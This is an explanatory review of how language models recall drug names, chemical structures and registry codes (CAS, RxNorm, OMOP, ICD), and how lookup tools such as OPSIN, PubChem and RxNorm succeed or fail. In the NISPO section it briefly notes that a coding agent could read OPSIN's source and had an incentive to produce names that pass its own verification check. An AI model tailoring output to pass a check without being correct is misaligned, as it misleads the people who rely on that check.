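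The models were even worse at going from structure to name. When Saadi and Wang gave six of them a SMILES string and asked for the common name, the two chemistry models, ChemDFM-v1.5 and v2.0, named 72 and 62 drugs, while the four general models named between one and seven. The general models could still recall a fair amount about the drugs from their common names. Qwen2-72B, for example, correctly stated what 43.5% of the drugs treat from the common name, but only 0.9% from the SMILES string. People use the word "sildenafil" when they write about what it treats, so models learn to associate that fact with the name.

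Chemistry software doesn't help a model match a name to a structure unless the software can look up names. *ChatGPT can now use RDKit!*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind ChemIQ, demonstrated this after OpenAI added the chemistry toolkit RDKit to ChatGPT. RDKit can draw a molecule from a SMILES string, but it has no database of drug names. When asked to draw sildenafil, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high both gave RDKit an invented structure to draw, apparently because they tried to recall the SMILES string from memory.

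A third model, o3, searched the web for the SMILES string and drew the right structure. This took nearly two minutes and cost an estimated 60 pence. GPT-4o also succeeded, and much faster, once the user told it to search for the string first. But o3 didn't always search. Later in the same session it drew nine famous drugs, and some of the structures didn't match their labels. These are a few attempts by one user, so they don't establish an error rate.

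### Trade names in medical questions

The best-known test of trade names is RABBITS, which Gallifant and colleagues built in 2024 from two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They began with RxNorm's links between 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brands, removed brand names that are also ordinary words (such as "Today"), and chose one brand for each of 525 generic names. A program then replaced the generic names in the questions and answers with these brand names. Two physicians removed questions where the swap changed the meaning, for example by putting a skin cream's brand name in a question about an injection. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

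Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average.

| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

A four-point fall could mean that models failed to recognise more or less than 4% of brands. The share could be higher because a model can often answer an exam question from the symptoms without knowing the drug, or guess correctly from four options. It could be lower because a model may recognise a brand but still answer wrongly when the wording is unfamiliar.

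The result is also harder to interpret because models may have memorised some of the exam questions. Gallifant and colleagues found overlapping passages in Dolma for 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's. They think this explains why the swap lowered scores less on MedQA, since a model that has memorised a question can still answer it after one word changes. Llama-3-70B, for instance, lost 2.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA. Another possible reason is that MedQA questions are long patient histories, in which the drug name is one of many clues.

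When Gallifant and colleagues asked models directly to match brand and generic drug names, the larger models scored over 97%. The test was multiple-choice, and choosing a name from a short list is easier than producing it. The test also covered drugs common enough to appear in exam questions.

Models that can match two names for the same drug don't always use that match when answering a request. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used 50 of the pairs to write requests that treat one drug as two, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 complied all 50 times. When the prompt also told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused 47 times and explained that the two names meant the same drug.

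Models identify brands more accurately when the brand name resembles the generic name. In *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (Chen, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o chose the right ATC code for 78.4% of Canadian product names, many of which contain the generic name, but for only 39.4% of RABBITS brands, which rarely do.

High scores for recognising trade names need a similar check. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling* reports that a language model identified 2,037 of 2,141 trade names (95%) in a test of AskFDALabel, a tool for searching US drug labels. But for 1,848 of those 2,037, the model only had to pick out the trade name from the user's question and pass it on unchanged. For the other 189, it substituted another name, such as risedronate sodium for Atelvia.

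### Brand names on Indian prescriptions

More recent models still make many mistakes with brands from outside the United States. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models images of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, three times each. Doctors there usually write only the brand name. The models had to transcribe each prescription and add each medicine's active ingredient, the only field they had to fill in from their own knowledge. The scorer ignored the order of ingredients in a combination product and accepted synonyms and salts of the same drug.

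| Model | Score on the medicine table | Invented medicines and wrong ingredients, 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 530 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 446 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 549 |

Each model made 0.7 to 1.0 of these errors per prescription. Somil and colleagues report that most were wrong ingredients for medicines that were actually on the page, and attribute them mainly to missing drug knowledge. They don't publish the exact split or the accuracy for ingredients alone, so the counts don't give an error rate for brand names.

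The results also don't fully separate reading errors from gaps in knowledge. A model that misreads a brand as a similar one may correctly give the ingredient of the wrong brand, and the scorer would still count a wrong ingredient on a real row. Handwriting clearly lowered scores elsewhere. With blanks counted as wrong, the models earned 46% to 51% of the available credit on fields that were hard to read and 64% to 70% on clear ones. Yet GPT-5.6, which had the best score on the medicine table, also made the most medication errors, so poor reading is unlikely to explain them all. Muse Spark's count may be lower partly because it left more fields blank than the others. Typing the same brand names into a prompt would remove the handwriting problem, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

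*Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model, includes a typed question asking what "EROSTIN 10MG" is. The answer is the antihistamine ebastine, and the marking guide warns against confusing the brand with Elestrin, an estradiol product. The base model replied that it couldn't identify the drug from the brand name alone. It scored zero, although this failure is much safer for a patient than mistaking the antihistamine for a hormone. After further training, the model answered correctly.

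### Look-alike names, foreign brands and new drugs

People often confuse drug names that look or sound alike. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) attributes up to one in four medication errors to such confusion and gives mercaptamine and mercaptopurine as an example. There seems to be no comparable rate for language models, but Mo and colleagues found individual cases in which OLMo recognised a name's ending but confused the drug with others that share it. OLMo described the antihistamine antazoline using the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, and credited seliciclib with targets and trial results from other "-ciclib" cancer drugs.

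Names made of ordinary words confuse models in a different way. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, most of them small, on the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models often took ingredients from the words of the name and filled the gaps with familiar herbs. One model listed licorice for 153 of the products, although only 55 contain it. When asked whether a given list of ingredients was right, the models were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

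Brand names from different countries can also be nearly identical. *Assessment of Orthographic Similarity of Drugs Names between Iran and Overseas* lists 100 close pairs, including Serozol, an Iranian brand of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, and Serozil, a foreign brand of the antibiotic cefprozil. Nobody appears to have measured how often models confuse such pairs, or whether they prompt the user for a brand's country. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) used a model to list brand names for psychiatric drugs, and guarded against confusion by restricting the prompt to nervous-system illnesses so that the model wouldn't return brands with the same name from other drug classes.

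Tests on newly approved drugs are missing too, but their results are easier to predict. If a drug was named after a model's training ended, the model never learned what the name refers to and cannot tell it from an invented one. Mo and colleagues' invented names are therefore a reasonable substitute. When they asked whether drugs such as "dimicillin" would work for a given condition, OLMo treated 39% of the names as real medicines, and Meditron3, a small model with medical training, accepted 71%. They then checked 70 answers in which various models had accepted an invented name. Of these, 79% contained facts about real drugs, often because the model had treated the invented name as a synonym or brand name of a real drug. A patient who asks about a new medicine could similarly get an accurate description of an older one.

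## Registry numbers and drug codes: memory compared with lookup

CAS numbers, RxNorm codes and OMOP concept numbers are serial codes, which a model without a lookup tool must remember or guess.

### Why serial codes are hard to recall

The characters of some medical codes carry part of the meaning. In ICD-10, an international list of diagnosis codes, codes starting with E cover hormonal and metabolic diseases such as diabetes. *Generalizable and Scalable Multistage Biomedical Concept Normalization Leveraging Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with C0011860, a code with essentially arbitrary characters from a large US collection of medical vocabularies.

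A wrong ending on an ICD-10 code usually gives a related disease, but wrong digits in a serial code can give something unrelated. In RxNorm, 214488 is a cough medicine (dextromethorphan and guaifenesin), and 214558 is a contraceptive (ethinyl estradiol and levonorgestrel). Both codes appear in the test data for *RxMap*, a tool for coding messy medication lists. RxNorm codes have no check digit, so this kind of error can't be detected from the code alone.

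CAS numbers have a check digit, but a random number that passes the check still has roughly a 30% chance of belonging to a real substance. Up to nine digits come before the check digit, which allows about a billion numbers that pass, and CAS has registered more than 300 million substances.

To memorise a code, a model must also have seen it beside the name. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024) proposed that models would do better with identifiers common in the literature. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested this idea on two lists of serial codes: the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs and symptoms, and the part of the Gene Ontology that covers cell components. They asked GPT-4o for the code for each official term and counted how often the terms and codes appear in PubMed Central,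 a free archive of biomedical papers.

| | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology, cell components |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tested | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| Average search hits for the term | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average search hits for the code | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o correct | 8.8% | 17.8% |

The phenotype terms were almost eight times as common as the cell terms, but their codes were one-ninth as common, and GPT-4o was half as accurate on them. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, had similar scores. About 40% of the phenotype terms had never been used to describe a disease in the ontology's own annotations, and only 0.3% of those were matched to the right code. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) similarly reports that correctly mapped terms had more common identifiers, while the frequency of the term predicted accuracy less consistently. A drug name can therefore be common in a model's training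 data even when its RxNorm code is very rare there.

The choice of test terms can change the result a lot. GPT-4o scored 62% on the same phenotype codes in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025). That test used 1,820 signs and symptoms from descriptions of inherited neurological diseases, whereas the 8.8% covers the whole ontology, including terms nobody uses. The scoring also accepted any equivalent term with its correct code. When the model was wrong, it had usually found the right term, or nearly the right one, but gave it another term's code.

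### Forty-eight medications with and without a server

*An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of drug codes. The test uses OMOP concept numbers, which are serial numbers like RxNorm codes but come from a separate list. The researchers built a server that lets a language model search Athena, the public OMOP vocabulary service.

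The model first converts the user's entry into a search term, such as "chest pain" when a user types "CP" as a condition. Athena returns a list of candidate concepts, and the model chooses one and reports its number, its official name and the reasons for the choice. The instructions forbid the model to invent numbers.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the server was necessary by running 48 medication terms with and without it, using the same prompt and output format. They chose medications because their names vary less than other medical terms, which should make them relatively easy.

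| Result for 48 terms | Without the server | With the server |
|---|---|---|
| Real number that matches its name | 0 | 48 |
| Real number that belongs to another concept | 43 (89.6%) | 0 |
| Number that does not exist | 5 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Average time per term | 2.13 seconds | 5.49 seconds |

Without the server, the model never left a term blank, and Ahn and colleagues put none of its 48 answers in their "no mapping found" category. The output format called for a concept number, which may have encouraged guessing.

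The test had only 48 numbers, so a model that could recall 6% of such numbers would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting none right. The system could run on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper doesn't identify which model produced these results, so the score of zero can't be attributed to either one.

Ahn and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful if the number was real and matched its name, even if the concept wasn't the best one for the term. The perfect score of 48 out of 48 therefore shows that the model reported codes faithfully once it could look them up, but not that it always chose the right concept.

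### Real codes and right codes

In the test without the server, checking each code against the official list would have caught only 5 of the 48 wrong answers, because the other 43 codes were on the list. Looking up the official name for each returned code and comparing it with the name the user asked about would have caught all 48. But anyone who can run that check has the database and could have searched it for the drug in the first place.

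Wrong but real codes also outnumber invented ones in larger tests of other code systems. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could supply billing codes from a New York hospital system when given their official descriptions. The plan covered diagnosis codes from ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, the US versions of the international list, and CPT codes for medical procedures. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could match phrases from hospital discharge summaries to codes in SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. The shares below were calculated from the accuracy and error rates in the three papers.

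| Test and model | Code system | Right | Real but wrong | Not a valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 | OMOP | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Soroush and colleagues, GPT-4 | ICD-9-CM | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Soroush and colleagues, GPT-4 | ICD-10-CM | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Soroush and colleagues, GPT-4 | CPT | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Born and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | SNOMED CT | 30% | 56% | 14% |
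| Born and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | SNOMED CT | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Born and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SNOMED CT | 39% | 42% | 19% |

In every row, a check for existence would miss at least two thirds of the errors. For ICD-9-CM it would miss 97%.

The GPT-4 results date from December 2023, and *Memorize and Rank* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same figure for ICD-9 codes, 45.16%. Neither figure is a good estimate of accuracy on drug codes, because ICD digits carry meaning. In 73% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-9-CM codes, at least the first three digits were right, which normally puts the answer in the correct group of diseases. A model that can roughly classify a disease can get part of its ICD code right, but rough classification doesn't help with an OMOP number.

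Soroush and colleagues' results also show how much common codes raise a score. GPT-4 got 45.9% of all 7,697 ICD-9-CM codes right, but 78.5% of a sample of 200 that favoured the codes the hospitals used most. In a year of records, the typical code in the full set appeared 18 times, while the typical code in the sample appeared about 1,500 times.

Born and colleagues found almost no such effect, with a correlation of −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. The two results are compatible because this study looked only at invented codes, not all errors, and counted concepts in hospital notes. Those notes rarely contain SNOMED CT codes, so a symptom can appear in thousands of them without giving a model any chance to learn its code.

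The SNOMED CT figures should be read with some caution too. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system, and they used its software to help prepare the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. The bias could affect the split between right and wrong codes, but not the share of invalid ones, which depends only on the official list. That list was the March 2025 US edition, so "invalid" includes retired codes and codes from other countries' editions.

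### The model against human mappers

Ahn and colleagues' second test measured whether the chosen codes were right. They took 150 terms for measurements, procedures and medications, already mapped by experts, from the health-record database of the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston. Two other medical experts each took half of the terms and rated both the existing mapping and the one from the model with the server. If a term had several human mappings, the best one counted.

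The model returned a real code for all 150 terms, and the human mappers had done so for 142. The ratings for those 142 were:

| Rating | Model with the server | Human mappers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 99 (69.7%) | 91 (64.1%) |
| Usable | 31 (21.8%) | 16 (11.3%) |
| Completely wrong | 12 (8.5%) | 35 (24.6%) |

All 12 of the model's completely wrong codes were real codes, so checking that each code exists would not have caught them. The server had stopped the model from inventing codes, but the model could still search for the wrong thing or choose the wrong candidate.

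The model did better than the human mappers mainly because it made fewer bad mistakes, with 23 fewer completely wrong mappings but only eight more optimal ones. A human error rate of almost one in four is surprisingly high for a database in use, and some of the mappings counted as errors may have followed local conventions that the raters didn't share. Ahn and colleagues don't say whether the raters knew which mappings came from the model. Each rater scored a different half of the terms, so we can't tell from the results how often two experts would agree.

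The eight terms that the human mappers left unmapped are harder to judge. Ahn and colleagues count them as extra successes for the model but leave them out of the comparison of ratings. Some may have had no suitable code, and for those a blank was the better answer. The paper also doesn't separate medications from measurements and procedures, so 8.5% is not an error rate for drugs.

Other tests also found that lookup nearly stops models from inventing codes but doesn't ensure that they choose the right one. Born and colleagues gave their models a search step that offered five candidate codes for each phrase. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. Accuracy remained poor, however. Scores for how closely the models' coded passages overlapped with the answer key rose from 5–9% to 12–15%, while F1 scores fell. KIRI, a dictionary-based program trained on similar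 notes, scored 50% on the overlap measure. A model can't choose the right code if it is not among the five candidates.

*Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on primary-care codes, with search results included in the prompt. Most models invented almost no codes, but the models rarely declined to choose a code, and in some cases they gave one for an unintelligible phrase.

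Better candidates can improve accuracy considerably. In the test on neurological signs and symptoms, a list of 20 likely matches raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 85% and that of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo from 51% to 88%. The older model had memorised fewer codes, but that was no longer a disadvantage when the list supplied them.

### RxNorm and NDC codes

There seems to be no published test of how often a model recalls RxNorm codes or National Drug Codes (NDCs) for a list of drug names. An NDC identifies a packaged drug product in the United States. It has separate parts for the company, the product and the package, so a model could get the company right and still give the code of a different drug.

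Lee and Lindsey (2024) collected NDCs for *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, a study of eight models, but reported no score for the NDCs. They restricted the main experiments to diagnosis codes after most of the models did badly on the categories of procedure and laboratory codes. In one experiment, they mixed fake diagnosis codes with real ones and told the models to describe only the real ones. GPT-4 ignored 36% of the fakes, and the other seven models ignored none.

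The paper also concludes that models do better with common codes, but two of its three examples have the wrong labels. G89.0 means central pain syndrome, not chronic pain, and W56.01 means a dolphin bite, not a blow from a sea lion. If the answer key contained the same mistakes, the scorers could have marked correct answers as wrong.

*Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) provides a little more evidence on OMOP numbers. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote database queries to find patients eligible for each of 19 clinical trials, a task that requires OMOP concept numbers. Over 760 attempts, 32.7% of the queries had faulty concept references. The most common fault (34.2% of the faults) was a valid concept of the wrong type, such as a drug where the query needed a disease. Another 28.7% were placeholders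 for someone to fill in later. One of the five prompts encouraged placeholders when a model was unsure, so models can at least sometimes mark a gap instead of guessing.

The same paper reports that GPT-4 mapped 72.7% of drug terms to the right OMOP concept. This does not contradict the zero out of 48, because the two tests measured different things. For the 72.7% figure, two experts decided which concept suited each term best, and a model can identify the right concept without remembering its number. Ahn and colleagues required both the number and the name to match.

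### CAS numbers

There doesn't seem to be a published rate for how accurately models recall CAS numbers from memory either. The closest measurement is of how accurately they copy the numbers from documents. In *Large language model-based screening of substances and their composition* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to extract each ingredient's CAS number, minimum concentration and maximum concentration from safety data sheets for cleaning products and air fresheners sold in Ireland and South Korea. An entry counted as correct only if all three values were right. On 301 entries from 59 products, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.94 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1.00.

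Half of GPT-4o's 28 recorded failures were entries it missed entirely on scanned sheets. The other 14 were seven missing CAS numbers, four wrong CAS numbers and three misread concentrations. In one case, the page showed ethanol's number, 64-17-5, but GPT-4o gave 56539-66-3, which passes the check-digit test but belongs to another solvent, 3-methoxy-3-methylbutan-1-ol.

Four wrong numbers in 301 entries is an error rate of about 1.3%. Recall from memory should be much less accurate than copying, but the study doesn't show how much less.

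Results for other codes suggest that accuracy would depend heavily on the substance. It is probably high for ethanol and aspirin, and close to zero for substances whose numbers rarely appear in public text, as it was for the unused phenotype terms. Accuracy on a laboratory's stock list would fall somewhere in between, but no published results allow a reliable estimate.

It's also unclear how many wrong answers would be real CAS numbers. That depends partly on whether models have learned to calculate the check digit when they guess. Classifying the errors would also be difficult. *EPA's DSSTox database*, which describes a chemical database at the US Environmental Protection Agency, treats a CAS number with the right format and check digit as only potentially valid until someone finds it in the commercial CAS database. The free CAS database is so small that a number's absence from it isn't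 evidence that a model invented the number.

Extra training can fix poor recall when the list is short enough. Ma and colleagues trained LLaMA2 7B, a small open model, on questions and answers about ICD-9 codes. The model recalled 4.69% of the codes from their definitions before this training and 99.87% afterwards. But ICD-9 has only about 13,000 codes, and the CAS registry has more than 20,000 times as many numbers. Even a model that memorised them all would lack the numbers CAS assigned after its training ended.

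## What lookup tools do and where they fail on their own

A model that looks up a name repeats the tool's mistakes. If a database lists the name under the wrong compound, the model will report the wrong compound even if it copies the record perfectly. If a model accepts every result, its error rate therefore can't be much lower than the tool's.

Three kinds of tool do most of this work, and each tends to fail in its own way.

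| Tool | Input | Process | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based parser (OPSIN) | a systematic name | builds the structure from the parts of the name | one structure or nothing | nothing |
| Synonym search (PubChem, CAS Common Chemistry) | any name | looks for the same text in a list of known names | one or more records, or nothing | a record for another salt, isomer or compound |
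| Approximate matching (RxNorm) | a drug name, perhaps misspelled or with a dose | ranks known names by similarity | a ranked list of codes | a similar name for another drug |

### How OPSIN reads a name

OPSIN, the Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature, has a dictionary of name parts and a grammar that determines which kinds of part can follow one another. It would convert 1-(3-methoxypyrrolidin-2-yl)ethanone, the name from the MolJSON example, in roughly four steps:

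1. Split the name into known parts: "1-", an opening bracket, "3-", "methoxy", "pyrrolidin", "2-yl", a closing bracket, "ethan" and "one".
2. Fetch a small structure for each part that represents atoms. "Ethan" is a chain of two carbons, "pyrrolidin" is a five-membered ring with nitrogen at position 1, and "methoxy" is an oxygen bonded to a carbon.
3. Join the structures at the numbered positions. The brackets show that the methoxy group belongs to the ring, so it goes on ring atom 3. Ring atom 2 bonds to carbon 1 of the chain, and "one" adds a double-bonded oxygen to that same carbon.
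4. Write the finished molecule as SMILES, which gives CC(=O)C1NCCC1OC.

GPT-5 made most of its errors when numbering fused rings or writing SMILES. OPSIN follows fixed rules for both. It also keeps the molecule as a set of atoms and bonds until the last step, so it has already worked out the structure when it writes the SMILES string.

OPSIN normally returns no structure if a name contains a part it doesn't recognise, which rules out most trade names and much laboratory shorthand. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, found that a chain of tools including OPSIN and PubChem couldn't resolve formulas such as KOtBu (potassium tert-butoxide). Lost formatting can also cause problems. Baskaran and colleagues give the example of methenamine, whose systematic name contains a 1 followed by a superscript "3,7". Copying the name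 as plain text can remove the superscript formatting and leave "13,7", which a parser must interpret the same way.

OPSIN makes few mistakes on the names it can read. When it fails, it usually returns no structure rather than a wrong one. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *NISPO*, cite a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98.7% to 99.2% from OPSIN's original publication. For 1,000 names, this means 987 to 992 correct structures, about 2 wrong ones, and 6 to 11 names with no structure.

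In the test by Shen and colleagues, OPSIN converted 98 of 100 names. With so few names, the true rate could be from about 93% to almost 100%, so the result is consistent with the original figures.

OPSIN can also correct errors from other tools. Chen and colleagues built ChemEAGLE, a system that extracts reactions from the diagrams and text of chemistry papers. In one paper, ChemEAGLE assembled a structure from a diagram with a methyl group at position 4. OPSIN converted the compound's written name to a structure with the group at position 5, which agreed with Reaxys, a manually curated reaction database.

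### NISPO and the limits of a round trip

A much larger test of OPSIN comes from work on NISPO, a program that does the reverse, writing systematic names from structures. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, wrote all of NISPO's code over 40 days while a researcher set the goals and steered the agent. Codex measured its progress by using OPSIN to convert NISPO's names back into structures and comparing them with the originals, including their stereochemistry.

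Runcie and colleagues then ran the check on 103 million molecules from PubChem. NISPO's names led back to the original structure for 98.1% of them, and PubChem's listed names, which come from the commercial program Lexichem, did so for 99.0%. About 2.3% of the test molecules were also in NISPO's development set, too few to change its score much.

The 99.0% figure is more useful for anyone who uses OPSIN as a lookup tool. It means OPSIN recovered the right structure from all but about a million of PubChem's names. Some of those failures must be OPSIN's and others Lexichem's, but the check doesn't show which are which. NISPO's extra failures are easier to attribute because PubChem's name passed and NISPO's did not for at least 0.9% of the molecules, so OPSIN can handle those molecules when they have a suitable name.

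Both scores apply only to fairly ordinary molecules. Runcie and colleagues kept molecules with up to 50 non-hydrogen atoms, all from a set of ten common elements. They left out isotope labels, radicals, and anything in more than one piece, which excludes most salts. Software generated the names, so they had no typing errors, trade names or laboratory shorthand. OPSIN would almost certainly score lower on names that people type.

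A successful round trip doesn't show that a name is good. For one molecule, NISPO generated a name containing "alpha-oxotryptamin", where a chemist would more likely use "indole-3-acetamide". The name treats the amide as tryptamine with an added oxygen and drops the final "e", both of which OPSIN accepts. NISPO also used the abbreviations "boc" and "triflyloxy", which OPSIN can parse but IUPAC's rules don't include, and sometimes named a plain four-carbon chain as a series of nested single carbons. Another parser might reject these names, and a chemist would find some hard to read.

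The check can even pass a wrong name. Suppose a naming program numbers a ring in the wrong direction and puts a chlorine at position 3 instead of 2. If the parser makes the same mistake, it will recover the original structure and the error will go undetected. This is a particular concern for NISPO because the agent could consult OPSIN's source code throughout development and had a strong incentive to produce names OPSIN would accept. Runcie and colleagues advise against using NISPO where names must follow IUPAC's rules strictly.

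### Searching databases by synonym

A synonym search can find common and trade names that a parser can't read, because it only has to match text. Its accuracy depends on who linked each name to a structure. In PubChem, the organisations that contribute records, called depositors, supply these links. *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing* (2024) reports substantial discrepancies both between depositors and within the records of a single depositor.

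PubChem resolves these conflicts by a vote. Each depositor has one vote per name, and PubChem assigns the name to a structure if at least 60% of the votes agree. If ten depositors list the same drug name, five for the free acid and five for its sodium salt, neither structure reaches 60%. PubChem can then compare the votes less strictly, using six levels of agreement that range from the exact structure to the same pattern of bonds in the parent compound. Once it ignores the sodium, all ten depositors agree. If they had instead split over two mirror-image forms, they would agree only at a level that ignores stereochemistry.

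The vote removes many stray synonyms, but depositors can agree and still be wrong. Baskaran and colleagues warn that errors spread as databases copy data from one another, so ten depositors may be repeating one old mistake. When depositors agree only on the parent compound, a program that needs a single SMILES string still has to choose between the acid and the salt.

Some lookups fail because the search requires identical text. The pesticide endosulfan, for example, is also spelled "endosulphan", and the names of PCB 150 vary in word order, hyphens and spaces. A lookup can also fail because the database has the right compound but not the name. Baskaran and colleagues found that PubChem's record for the pollutant 6-OH BDE-68 didn't list that name as a synonym, although a published study had used it.

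Other names fit more than one compound. "DDT" usually means the 4,4′ form but can also mean the 2,4′ form. "Hexabromocyclododecane" describes a ring of twelve carbons with six bromines but doesn't give the bromines' positions, so it fits 77 arrangements before counting stereoisomers. Regulators normally mean the 1,2,5,6,9,10 arrangement, which has 16 stereoisomers. A search may therefore return a compound that fits the name but isn't the one in the user's sample.

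CAS Common Chemistry, CAS's free database, is more authoritative but covers less than 0.2% of the CAS registry. It probably covers a far higher share of everyday questions, because CAS chose regulated chemicals, ingredients of consumer products, and substances common in undergraduate courses.

A program needs two requests to get a structure from a name. The first returns a list of matching substances, each with a name, a CAS number and a picture. The second uses the CAS number of one match to get its SMILES, synonyms and any deleted CAS numbers. If the list has several entries, the program or the model has to choose one, and a wrong choice gives a valid record for another substance. The search accepts exact names or a wildcard at the end, so "endosul*" could match both spellings of endosulfan, along with any other name that starts that way.

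Even the right record may contain a wrong structure. Jacobs and colleagues explain that CAS stores structures in its own format, and that converting them to SMILES and other public formats can introduce errors. A record's CAS number is therefore more reliable than its SMILES.

Automatic lookups can carry such errors into large datasets unnoticed. In *Dataset on aquatic ecotoxicity predictions of 2697 chemicals*, Svedberg, Inostroza and colleagues (2023) used software to convert CAS numbers to SMILES, then predicted toxicity from the SMILES. They warn that the conversion may have misidentified some chemicals and isomers, but don't estimate how many.

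They did catch failures that left a CAS number missing. One of their sources listed 187 pesticides, 37 of them by name only. They searched for the missing numbers, first automatically and then by hand, and discarded 17 chemicals and mixtures for which they found none. They also corrected a mistyped number, 1523233-91-1, to 153233-91-1. The check digit would not have revealed this error, because the weighted sum for the mistyped number is 131, whose last digit matches the check digit of 1. A wrong isomer would have been even harder to spot, because it has a valid structure and produces a plausible toxicity prediction.

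### How RxNorm ranks similar names

People write drug names with doses, abbreviations and spelling mistakes, so exact matching misses many of them. *preon* (2024) tested a program that matches drug names in cancer research. Exact matching alone had an F1 score of 87%. Allowing names to match on short runs of shared letters or words added four points, and allowing a limited number of letter changes added four more. The test used the cut-off for partial matches that worked best on this test set, so the gain may be a little smaller elsewhere.

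RxNorm offers a similar service, called approximate matching. According to *RxMap*, it breaks the user's text and each known drug name into sets of words and scores each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two sets share divided by the number of different words in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, "aspirin 325 mg tablet" has four words. "Aspirin 325 MG Oral Tablet" has the same four plus "oral", so the score is 4/5, or 0.80. The table compares this with two other candidates and shows what happens when the user misspells aspirin.

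| Candidate | Score for "aspirin 325 mg tablet" | Score for "asprin 325 mg tablet" |
|---|---|---|
| aspirin 325 MG Oral Tablet | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| aspirin 81 MG Oral Tablet | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| acetaminophen 325 MG Oral Tablet | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the correct spelling, the right product scores well above the others, but the formula gives a different drug the same score as a different strength of aspirin. It weights every word equally, although "aspirin" matters far more than "325" or "tablet". With the misspelling, acetaminophen ties with the right answer and scores higher than the lower dose of aspirin.

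These scores come from the formula alone. The real service also allows for spelling mistakes and word variants, which should normally put aspirin back on top. But a program that tolerates misspellings has to match an unknown word to a known one, and it can pick the wrong one. The risk is greatest when the right name isn't in the vocabulary. If RxNorm has no entry for the antihistamine brand Erostin, for example, the closest spelling could be something like Elestrin, an estradiol product. Better ranking wouldn't help, because the right drug wouldn't be on the list.

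*Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada* (2025) describes a pipeline for Canadian reports of side effects that accepts RxNorm's single best match without further checks. If RxNorm returns nothing, perhaps because the product isn't sold in the United States, the pipeline searches Athena, which covers more vocabularies. But if a Canadian brand is missing from RxNorm and RxNorm returns a drug with a similar name, the pipeline records the wrong drug and never searches Athena, which might have had the right one.

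In a pipeline like this, as in any chain of tools that stops at the first answer, a wrong record does more harm than a blank, because a name left blank goes on to the next tool or to a person. One remedy is to request several candidates and reject any that don't contain a recognisable form of the drug's name, though this would leave more names blank.

### An audit of a complete chain

ChemEAGLE uses such a chain for reagent and solvent names. It first checks a hand-made list of common abbreviations, then searches PubChem, then tries OPSIN. Abbreviations on the list are never searched in PubChem, where they might match the wrong record because short abbreviations can also be synonyms for unrelated compounds. When ChemEAGLE does search PubChem, it checks the synonyms strictly before accepting a result.

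Chen and colleagues audited the chain on the names in their test set of reaction diagrams. They switched off the list of abbreviations to see what the general tools could do alone. The set had 190 different names, which occurred 1,724 times in total.

| Result | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct structure | 1,509 | 87.5% |
| No structure | 182 | 10.6% |
| Different structure from the reference, with the reference at fault | 33 | 1.9% |

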